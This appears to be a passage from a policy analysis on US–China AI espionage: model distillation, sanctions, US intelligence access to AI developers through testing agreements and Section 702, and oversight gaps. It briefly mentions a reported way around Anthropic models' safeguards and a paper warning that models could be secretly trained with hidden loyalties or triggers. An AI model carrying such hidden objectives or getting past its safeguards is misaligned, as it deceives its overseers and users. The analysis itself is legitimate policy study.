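It did restrict some of the accused companies for other reasons. In June the Pentagon added Alibaba, along with Baidu and Tencent, to its list of Chinese military companies. Two weeks later China restricted 56 American entities, probably in response, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

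The rule on renting advanced chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November and may hurt more. Some operators that already supply Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* relays a Reuters report that Zhipu's next flagship model was behind schedule and could slip further because of the rule. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

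But the chip rule does little to deter distillation. It applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have copied an American model, so a company that stops copying gets no relief. It could encourage distillation, because a lab short of chips has more reason to use answers already produced on someone else's chips.

### The Just Security plan

Just Security proposes three phases of penalties tied more closely to the conduct. The Commerce Department would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If the labs continued the conduct, the president would declare a national emergency over the theft of American AI capabilities. He could then stop American cloud companies from renting the labs computing power for training, and sanction both the engineers who ran the campaigns and the proxy services that supplied the accounts. The final phase would freeze the labs' American assets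 and threaten foreign cloud companies that kept serving them. At each phase, the government would say what the labs must do to get the penalties lifted.

Unlike the chip rule, the plan gives the labs a reason to stop. It also doesn't require proof that anyone stole a trade secret. The 2023 trade-secret law is a less certain basis for sanctions, because no court has settled whether systematically collected model answers can be trade secrets.

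Zhipu's record is a reason to doubt the first phase. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Anthropic later accused Zhipu of distilling Claude in June and July 2026. The listing did not prevent the alleged copying, though it isn't a direct test of the plan because it was not a penalty for distillation. A company already on the list also has less to fear from a threat to put it there. Listed companies can also create new subsidiaries within weeks. The final phase would deal with this better because it would automatically cover companies owned by listed ones.

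Critics call American complaints hypocritical because American developers trained their own models on material scraped from the internet, often without permission. Just Security replies that copyright owners can sue those developers in American courts, and that the government has a separate interest in keeping American capabilities out of Chinese military systems. That reply is reasonable on national security grounds, but it is less likely to persuade other governments that Washington is defending a general rule against taking what others have made.

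### Do indictments and sanctions deter?

In May 2014 the United States charged five officers of the Chinese army's Unit 61398 with hacking American nuclear, metals and solar companies. American prosecutors had never before charged another state's officers with this kind of theft. China withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues, and none of the five has stood trial.

FireEye reported that Chinese break-ins began to fall in the middle of that year. The decline is some evidence of deterrence, but it had too many other possible causes to tell how much the indictment contributed.

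The threat of sanctions is more likely to have influenced Beijing. In April 2015 President Obama created a sanctions programme for hackers and the companies that profited from their hacking. In August American officials let it be known that they were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington in September, shortly before his own visit, and the promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking followed. China had a lot to lose if the visit went badly, and it had a good idea of how to prevent that.

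In December 2018, Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams argued on the legal website Lawfare that the indictment strategy had failed, because the theft had continued even as the United States kept charging Chinese hackers. They also worried that charging people the government couldn't arrest made it look weak.

In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a company it connected with the Salt Typhoon break-ins at American telecommunications firms, Dark Reading reported. That August, agencies from 13 countries linked the company and two others to the work of Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and warned that the hackers were still targeting networks around the world.

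The United States sometimes catches a foreign intelligence officer. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, of China's Ministry of State Security, in 2018 after he travelled there to meet an engineer from an American jet-engine maker. An American court sentenced him to 20 years, but he went home in a prisoner exchange in November 2024. Arrests can endanger other people. In 2014 Canada detained a Chinese businessman at the United States' request over the theft of military aircraft data, and within weeks China detained a Canadian couple who ran a café near the North Korean border.

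Charging a state-owned company has not worked much better. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its economic espionage case against Pangang, which the Chinese state owns, after 15 years. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the department can't bring the same charges again (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, 2026).

Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer view indictments more favourably in *Persistent Enforcement* (2020). They argue that charges can serve purposes besides deterring the next theft, such as providing a basis for sanctions and making clear what the United States considers unacceptable. The 2014 case offers some support. Prosecutors accused the officers of stealing commercial secrets, not of spying in general, and in 2015 China and then the G20 accepted a similar distinction. An indictment also sets out evidence in more detail than most official accusations,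 so other governments can judge it.

But the distinction did not stop the theft for long, and China never accepted the charges themselves. Supporters of indictments can always say that a norm takes longer to develop, so they should say in advance what would count as failure. Sceptics' claims are also hard to test, because nobody can count the operations that a spy agency cancelled. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2019 that the agencies responsible had not assessed how well sanctions achieved broader policy goals. The studies it reviewed suggested that sanctions worked better when the target already depended on the United States, or when countries imposed them through an international organisation.

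On that evidence, the threat of sanctions should work best against a company that needs American chips or customers and can stop the offending conduct without losing too much. Indictments do little to deter an intelligence officer who never leaves China, but an engineer living in California can go to prison and lose his career. Even a modest chance of arrest may deter him, although Ding's sentence made that prospect less frightening than the maximum terms suggest.

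### Large trading partners and friends

The United States often chooses not to use its legal power to punish Chinese companies. A government committee approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department had still not listed them by June 2026, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (The Straits Times, 2026). The department had added no companies to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, reportedly wanted to avoid raising tensions with China. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said that trade policy was "overshadowing" a critical security tool.

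China can retaliate against a penalty by restricting exports of processed rare earths, which American factories need for cars, aircraft and chip-making equipment. It controls much of the world's supply, and the United States has little capacity to replace the heavier ones. Manufacturers would feel the loss at once and complain, while nobody would see the thefts that the penalty deterred. The US government is therefore constantly tempted to postpone enforcement until after the next trade negotiation.

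This helps explain why the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, a small start-up, while DeepSeek stayed off the Entity List. It also weakens the threats Washington does make. If Chinese companies expect their government to bargain penalties away, as Xi and Trump did with the export ban on ZTE, they have less reason to change their behavior.

When a friendly state is caught spying, the target country usually punishes only the individuals involved. An American court sentenced Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst, to life in prison in 1987 for spying for Israel, but the United States continued to give Israel military aid. France asked five Americans to leave in 1995 over alleged political and economic spying, but remained a US ally. Allies have reason to hold back because they depend on each other for intelligence, military bases and weapons sales. A public case could also force the target country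 to reveal how it monitors its allies.

Saudi Arabia has benefited from similar interests. Prosecutors accused two former Twitter employees of collecting information for Saudi officials. A jury convicted one, and the other left for Saudi Arabia before he could be arrested. In November 2025 the United States nevertheless approved the sale of advanced AI chips to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. If investigators linked the recordings from OpenAI's conference room to the Saudi government, the United States would have the same reasons to punish only the engineer.

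An AI developer can still shut out an ally's safety testers when its own government won't act against the ally for spying. But the government may press the developer to forgive the ally, and a developer that depends on government contracts or export licences would find that pressure hard to resist.

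## When the developer's own government collects

An AI developer's home government can order the company to hand over material that a foreign government would have to steal, and can often get it just by asking. International rules barely restrict this, because the law of sovereignty and the norm against commercial espionage govern how states treat each other. When the United States obtains an American company's secrets, it has not entered another country's territory or stolen from another country's industry. Any restraint has to come from domestic law and the people who enforce it, or from the company refusing.

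A lawful order can still amount to intelligence collection. A company that hands over a customer's conversations to avoid a daily fine has not agreed to let a spy agency use them.

### Spying on a developer and spying through it

A government can spy on a developer to learn the company's own secrets, such as an unreleased model's capabilities, or spy through the developer to learn about its users, such as what a foreign diplomat has been asking a chatbot.

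American law makes it fairly hard for the government to spy on an American developer. To intercept the company's internal messages for intelligence purposes, the government normally needs an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). The intelligence agencies must also follow Executive Order 12333, which a president can change without Congress's approval. It bars agencies such as the CIA from collecting foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of "United States persons", a category that includes most American companies.

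The same order lets agencies collect information about a company with the company's consent, and a testing agreement can include that consent. The wording of these agreements therefore protects a developer's secrets more than surveillance law does.

### Testing and early access

In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators "from across government" may take part, and testing can happen in classified settings. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that has included the NSA since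 2024.

So an intelligence agency can probably learn what CAISI finds without anyone breaking a rule. The announcement mentions no limit on sharing results, but it doesn't include the agreements' terms. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority, but it does little to stop one agency from officially sharing them with another. The announcement doesn't mention user data, which testers rarely need.

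The NSA gained a formal role in June, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, but leaves officials to design them with the developers. It also says that nothing in the relevant section authorises a compulsory licence. In the RUSI commentary *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel raises two questions that the order doesn't settle. She asks whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was simply the period the two sides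 could agree on, and whether the government may look only at the capability it is assessing.

These details matter because the NSA both defends American networks and breaks into foreign ones. It has reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* A developer that supplies a model to the agency may have agreed to its use for spying, but one that submits a model for a safety review has not necessarily agreed to help plan an attack.

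The order also directs the Treasury, in consultation with the NSA and others, to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies can help find software vulnerabilities and get them fixed. Companies that take part may end up showing the NSA flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and the order doesn't forbid the agency from exploiting them in the meantime.

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It directs the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect their technology from theft. Agencies may share intelligence on threats, stage joint mock attacks and help vet staff. This would help a company worried about Chinese spies, but it would also give the company's own government a close view of its defences and employees. The memorandum's instruction to collect intelligence on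 AI technology covers only foreign technology, but the memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so the public can't read all of its instructions.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has also coordinated the government's dealings with AI companies since October. He leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force is reviewing how the government receives reports of hacks and breaches. A developer that thought an intelligence agency had misused its test results might have to complain to the official who oversees the intelligence agencies.

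Some people think the government sees too little. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, estimates in *Under the Radar* that in early 2026 developers' internal models were about two months ahead of anything public. It proposes that companies give the government access to a model as soon as it passes their previous best, or send officials regular reports. The defensive case for this is reasonable, because a foreign state might steal such a model before American officials knew it existed. But the proposal would also create another place to steal from, and the personnel-office breach shows that government systems aren't always safer than a company's.

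### Orders to hand over user data

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has been an important legal basis for spying through American companies. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit procedures for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collect. Once the surveillance court approves these procedures, the government can send companies "directives" that require their help. The targets must be foreigners outside the United States, and no judge approves them individually. Agencies target hundreds of thousands of people a year and also collect messages from Americans who are in touch with them.

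The law applies to "electronic communication service providers", which include companies that process or store data for the public over a network. A company that runs a chatbot probably fits that description.

Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but existing directives remain in force until the court's last approval runs out on 17 March 2027. A company that refuses to comply risks a fine of $250,000 a day. It can challenge a directive, and the court has 30 days to decide, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026). According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Clayton told a hearing in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. The transitional rules clearly protect directives issued before the lapse, but it is less clear whether the government can now serve one on an AI company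 that had never received one.

Unless Congress renews Section 702, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target after March. Under Section 702, an agency could target a researcher at a Chinese AI company who discusses his work with an American chatbot, because he is a foreigner abroad whose messages may contain foreign intelligence. To get an individual order, the agency would have to show probable cause that he was an agent of a foreign power, and a job at a private company might not be enough.

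The FBI can still use a national security letter to demand account records from a communications provider, such as a customer's name and address, without a judge's approval. It can't use one to get the content of conversations. The FBI usually attaches a secrecy order that stops the company from telling the customer, though the company can make the government justify the secrecy in court. Section 702 directives also require companies to keep the collection secret. Companies may publish the number of national security demands they receive only in broad bands. If a developer reports 0 to 499, users can't tell whether it has received hundreds or none.

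The main American safeguards depend on what an agency wants:

| What the agency wants | Usual lawful route | Main safeguard | Weak point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreleased models and test results | Testing agreement | Terms the developer negotiated | The developer may be afraid to refuse |
| A developer's internal messages | Individual surveillance order | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | The court works in secret |
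| A foreigner's chats | Section 702 directive, until March 2027 | Yearly court approval of procedures | No judge approves the target |
| An American's chats | Warrant or individual surveillance order | Constitutional ban on unreasonable searches | The FBI can search messages collected under Section 702 without a warrant |
| Account records | National security letter | Court review if the company objects | The user usually doesn't know |

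Foreign users also have a limited remedy. President Biden's 2022 order on signals intelligence lets people from approved countries, including those in the European Union, complain about unlawful American surveillance. A special review court can hear their appeals, but it won't tell them whether anyone spied on them.

### What it costs to refuse

Anthropic's disputes with Washington show how much pressure the government can put on a developer. In early 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company sued. The dispute was about how the government could use the model, not about the company's secrets or its users' data, but other developers could see what might happen to them if they refused a government request.

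On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company couldn't easily separate them from other users, so it suspended both models for all customers. Officials said they had learned of a way around the models' safeguards, reportedly from Amazon. Nobody has shown that the order was retaliation for the earlier refusal. The department eased the restrictions on 26 June and lifted those on Fable 5 four days later.

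In RUSI's commentary, Hurel argues that a company in Anthropic's position has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects to see advanced models early, whatever the executive order says. It calls the arrangement "state access without formal state control".

NSPM-11 adds to the pressure by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to switch off or alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. A company could decline to share test results without clearly breaking this policy, but it might not want to risk officials deciding otherwise.

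Some companies have refused government demands and survived. In 2016 Apple fought a court order to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI dropped the case after it found another way in, so no higher court ruled on the dispute. Apple was very profitable and didn't depend on government contracts. A developer that needs export approvals and is trying to sell to the Pentagon would take a bigger risk by refusing.

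### China and Britain

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Lawyers hired by Huawei have argued that the law doesn't force companies to build backdoors into their products. Even if they are right, a Chinese AI company that received an improper demand would have to challenge the security services in courts that the Communist Party controls. An American company may well lose in the surveillance court, but it can put its case to a judge whom the president can't dismiss.

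China also requires companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry's system passed such reports to bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security. The American clearinghouse could give the NSA similar information, but companies choose whether to take part.

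The Cairo Review describes Beijing's approach as "state steering". Officials can influence AI companies through security reviews, model registration and access to computing power, so they have little need to seize one. They also have reason to be careful, because a lab that answered mainly to officials might lose its best researchers and fall behind.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers order companies to help intercept communications, and usually bars the companies from revealing it. For the most intrusive warrants, a senior judge must also approve the minister's decision, which is a stronger check than the United States applies to individual targets under Section 702. The British law is separate from the AI Security Institute's voluntary testing.

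The Act can also apply to foreign companies with British users, so a developer may face demands from several governments. In early 2025 The Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into encrypted backups. Apple instead withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. American officials objected, and in August they announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but later reports described a new order limited to British users. Apple had a powerful home government to argue for it, and would not have had that help if Washington had issued the order.

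### Who checks the executive branch

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, argued in 2026 that the executive branch can't be trusted to investigate itself. Its paper, *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, is about hidden objectives in models, not espionage, and warns that someone could secretly train a model to favour a particular official or company. Officials have much more reason to look for a model that favours its developer or a foreign power than for one that favours them. They also control contracts, chip export licences and antitrust cases, so a developer might try to please them without being asked.

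The paper points out that the access an agency needs to check a model also helps it influence the model. A similar argument applies to collection. The NSA has a strong motive to find Chinese spies at OpenAI, but little motive to ask whether its own staff have used OpenAI's test results for a purpose the company didn't agree to.

FAI wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office. In another version of the argument, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. Britain's institute and private evaluators such as METR also test frontier models, so both versions go too far in claiming that every institution now able to evaluate them is inside the executive branch. But the British and private evaluators examine models and companies, and have no power to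 inspect what an American agency does with the information it receives. An evaluator in Congress would also need that power to help protect developers against spying.

The courts sometimes restrain the agencies. In March 2026 the surveillance court found "major compliance problems" with Section 702, according to Senator Ron Wyden. CyberScoop reported that the Justice Department appealed because the ruling stopped it from using certain tools to analyse communications. The ruling was still secret in late June, so the public had to rely on Wyden's description. The court reviews only the kinds of surveillance that the law puts under its oversight. If a developer voluntarily gives CAISI its results and CAISI passes them to the NSA, no judge has to approve either step.

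Congress showed its power when it let Section 702 expire, but collection continued under the old court approval. The parties had been close to an extension until Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no demonstrated national security experience, as acting intelligence chief, and Democrats withdrew their support (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026, *FISA*). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by November, with Clayton in the job, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress arrived. Wyden was holding out for major reforms, including a warrant requirement for searching the collected data for Americans. None of this would limit how agencies share a developer's test results.

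Inspectors general can examine classified programmes and report to Congress, but they are vulnerable to the presidents they monitor. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate them. Also in January 2025, Trump removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews surveillance programmes, which left it without a quorum. *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026) says that the government has deliberately disabled its oversight bodies. That is a fair description of the privacy board but an overstatement about the whole system, since the courts and Congress still function.

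Company staff can object only to what they know about. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. By contrast, Reuters reported in 2016, citing former employees, that Yahoo had secretly built software to search all its customers' incoming email for American intelligence. Yahoo's security team had not known about it, and at first thought hackers had installed it. The head of security, Alex Stamos, resigned. Yahoo called the report misleading. An AI developer's security staff could likewise mistake government surveillance for a hack if a few executives complied with a secret order without telling them.

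### Allies and foreign customers

Foreign customers could restrain Washington by leaving American AI developers, but most foreign customers of American technology companies stayed after the Snowden disclosures. AI customers have more alternatives than those customers did, because they can download capable Chinese models and run them on their own computers. According to RUSI's commentary, Singapore's national AI programme is building on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei is marketing DeepSeek to African and Latin American customers.

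Hurel thinks privileged American access will increase allies' mistrust, though she doesn't object to governments testing models. The European Union's AI Office can also demand information from developers and evaluate their models, but its powers are set out in a published law. Under the American order, the government gets its preview before any other country or organisation, using a threshold outsiders can't see. An ally doesn't know what the NSA learns during those 30 days, or whether it might use a new model against the ally's networks before the ally can prepare.

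Europe and Britain are already trying to depend less on American AI. The European Commission has proposed a package on "technological sovereignty", and a group of British companies that includes the arms maker BAE Systems plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Hurel connects these efforts to the preview and to the order that cut off Anthropic's models. But a government that isn't worried about American spying might still want its own model because it fears losing access. Some of the regional models she mentions, such as Latin America's Latam-GPT, appeared before the June measures, so they can't be a response to them.

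Fear of surveillance is easier to see in Europe's debates about cloud computing. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European cloud services. That promise would help customers who fear being cut off, but not those who fear a secret order to hand over data.

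An ally could reasonably ask Washington to publish who sees an early model, for what purpose and for how long, without asking for the test results. If the ally remained suspicious, it could run an open model on its own servers, where no American or Chinese directive would give anyone its users' questions. It would then have to check the model for hidden triggers and accept that it might be less capable than the best American ones.
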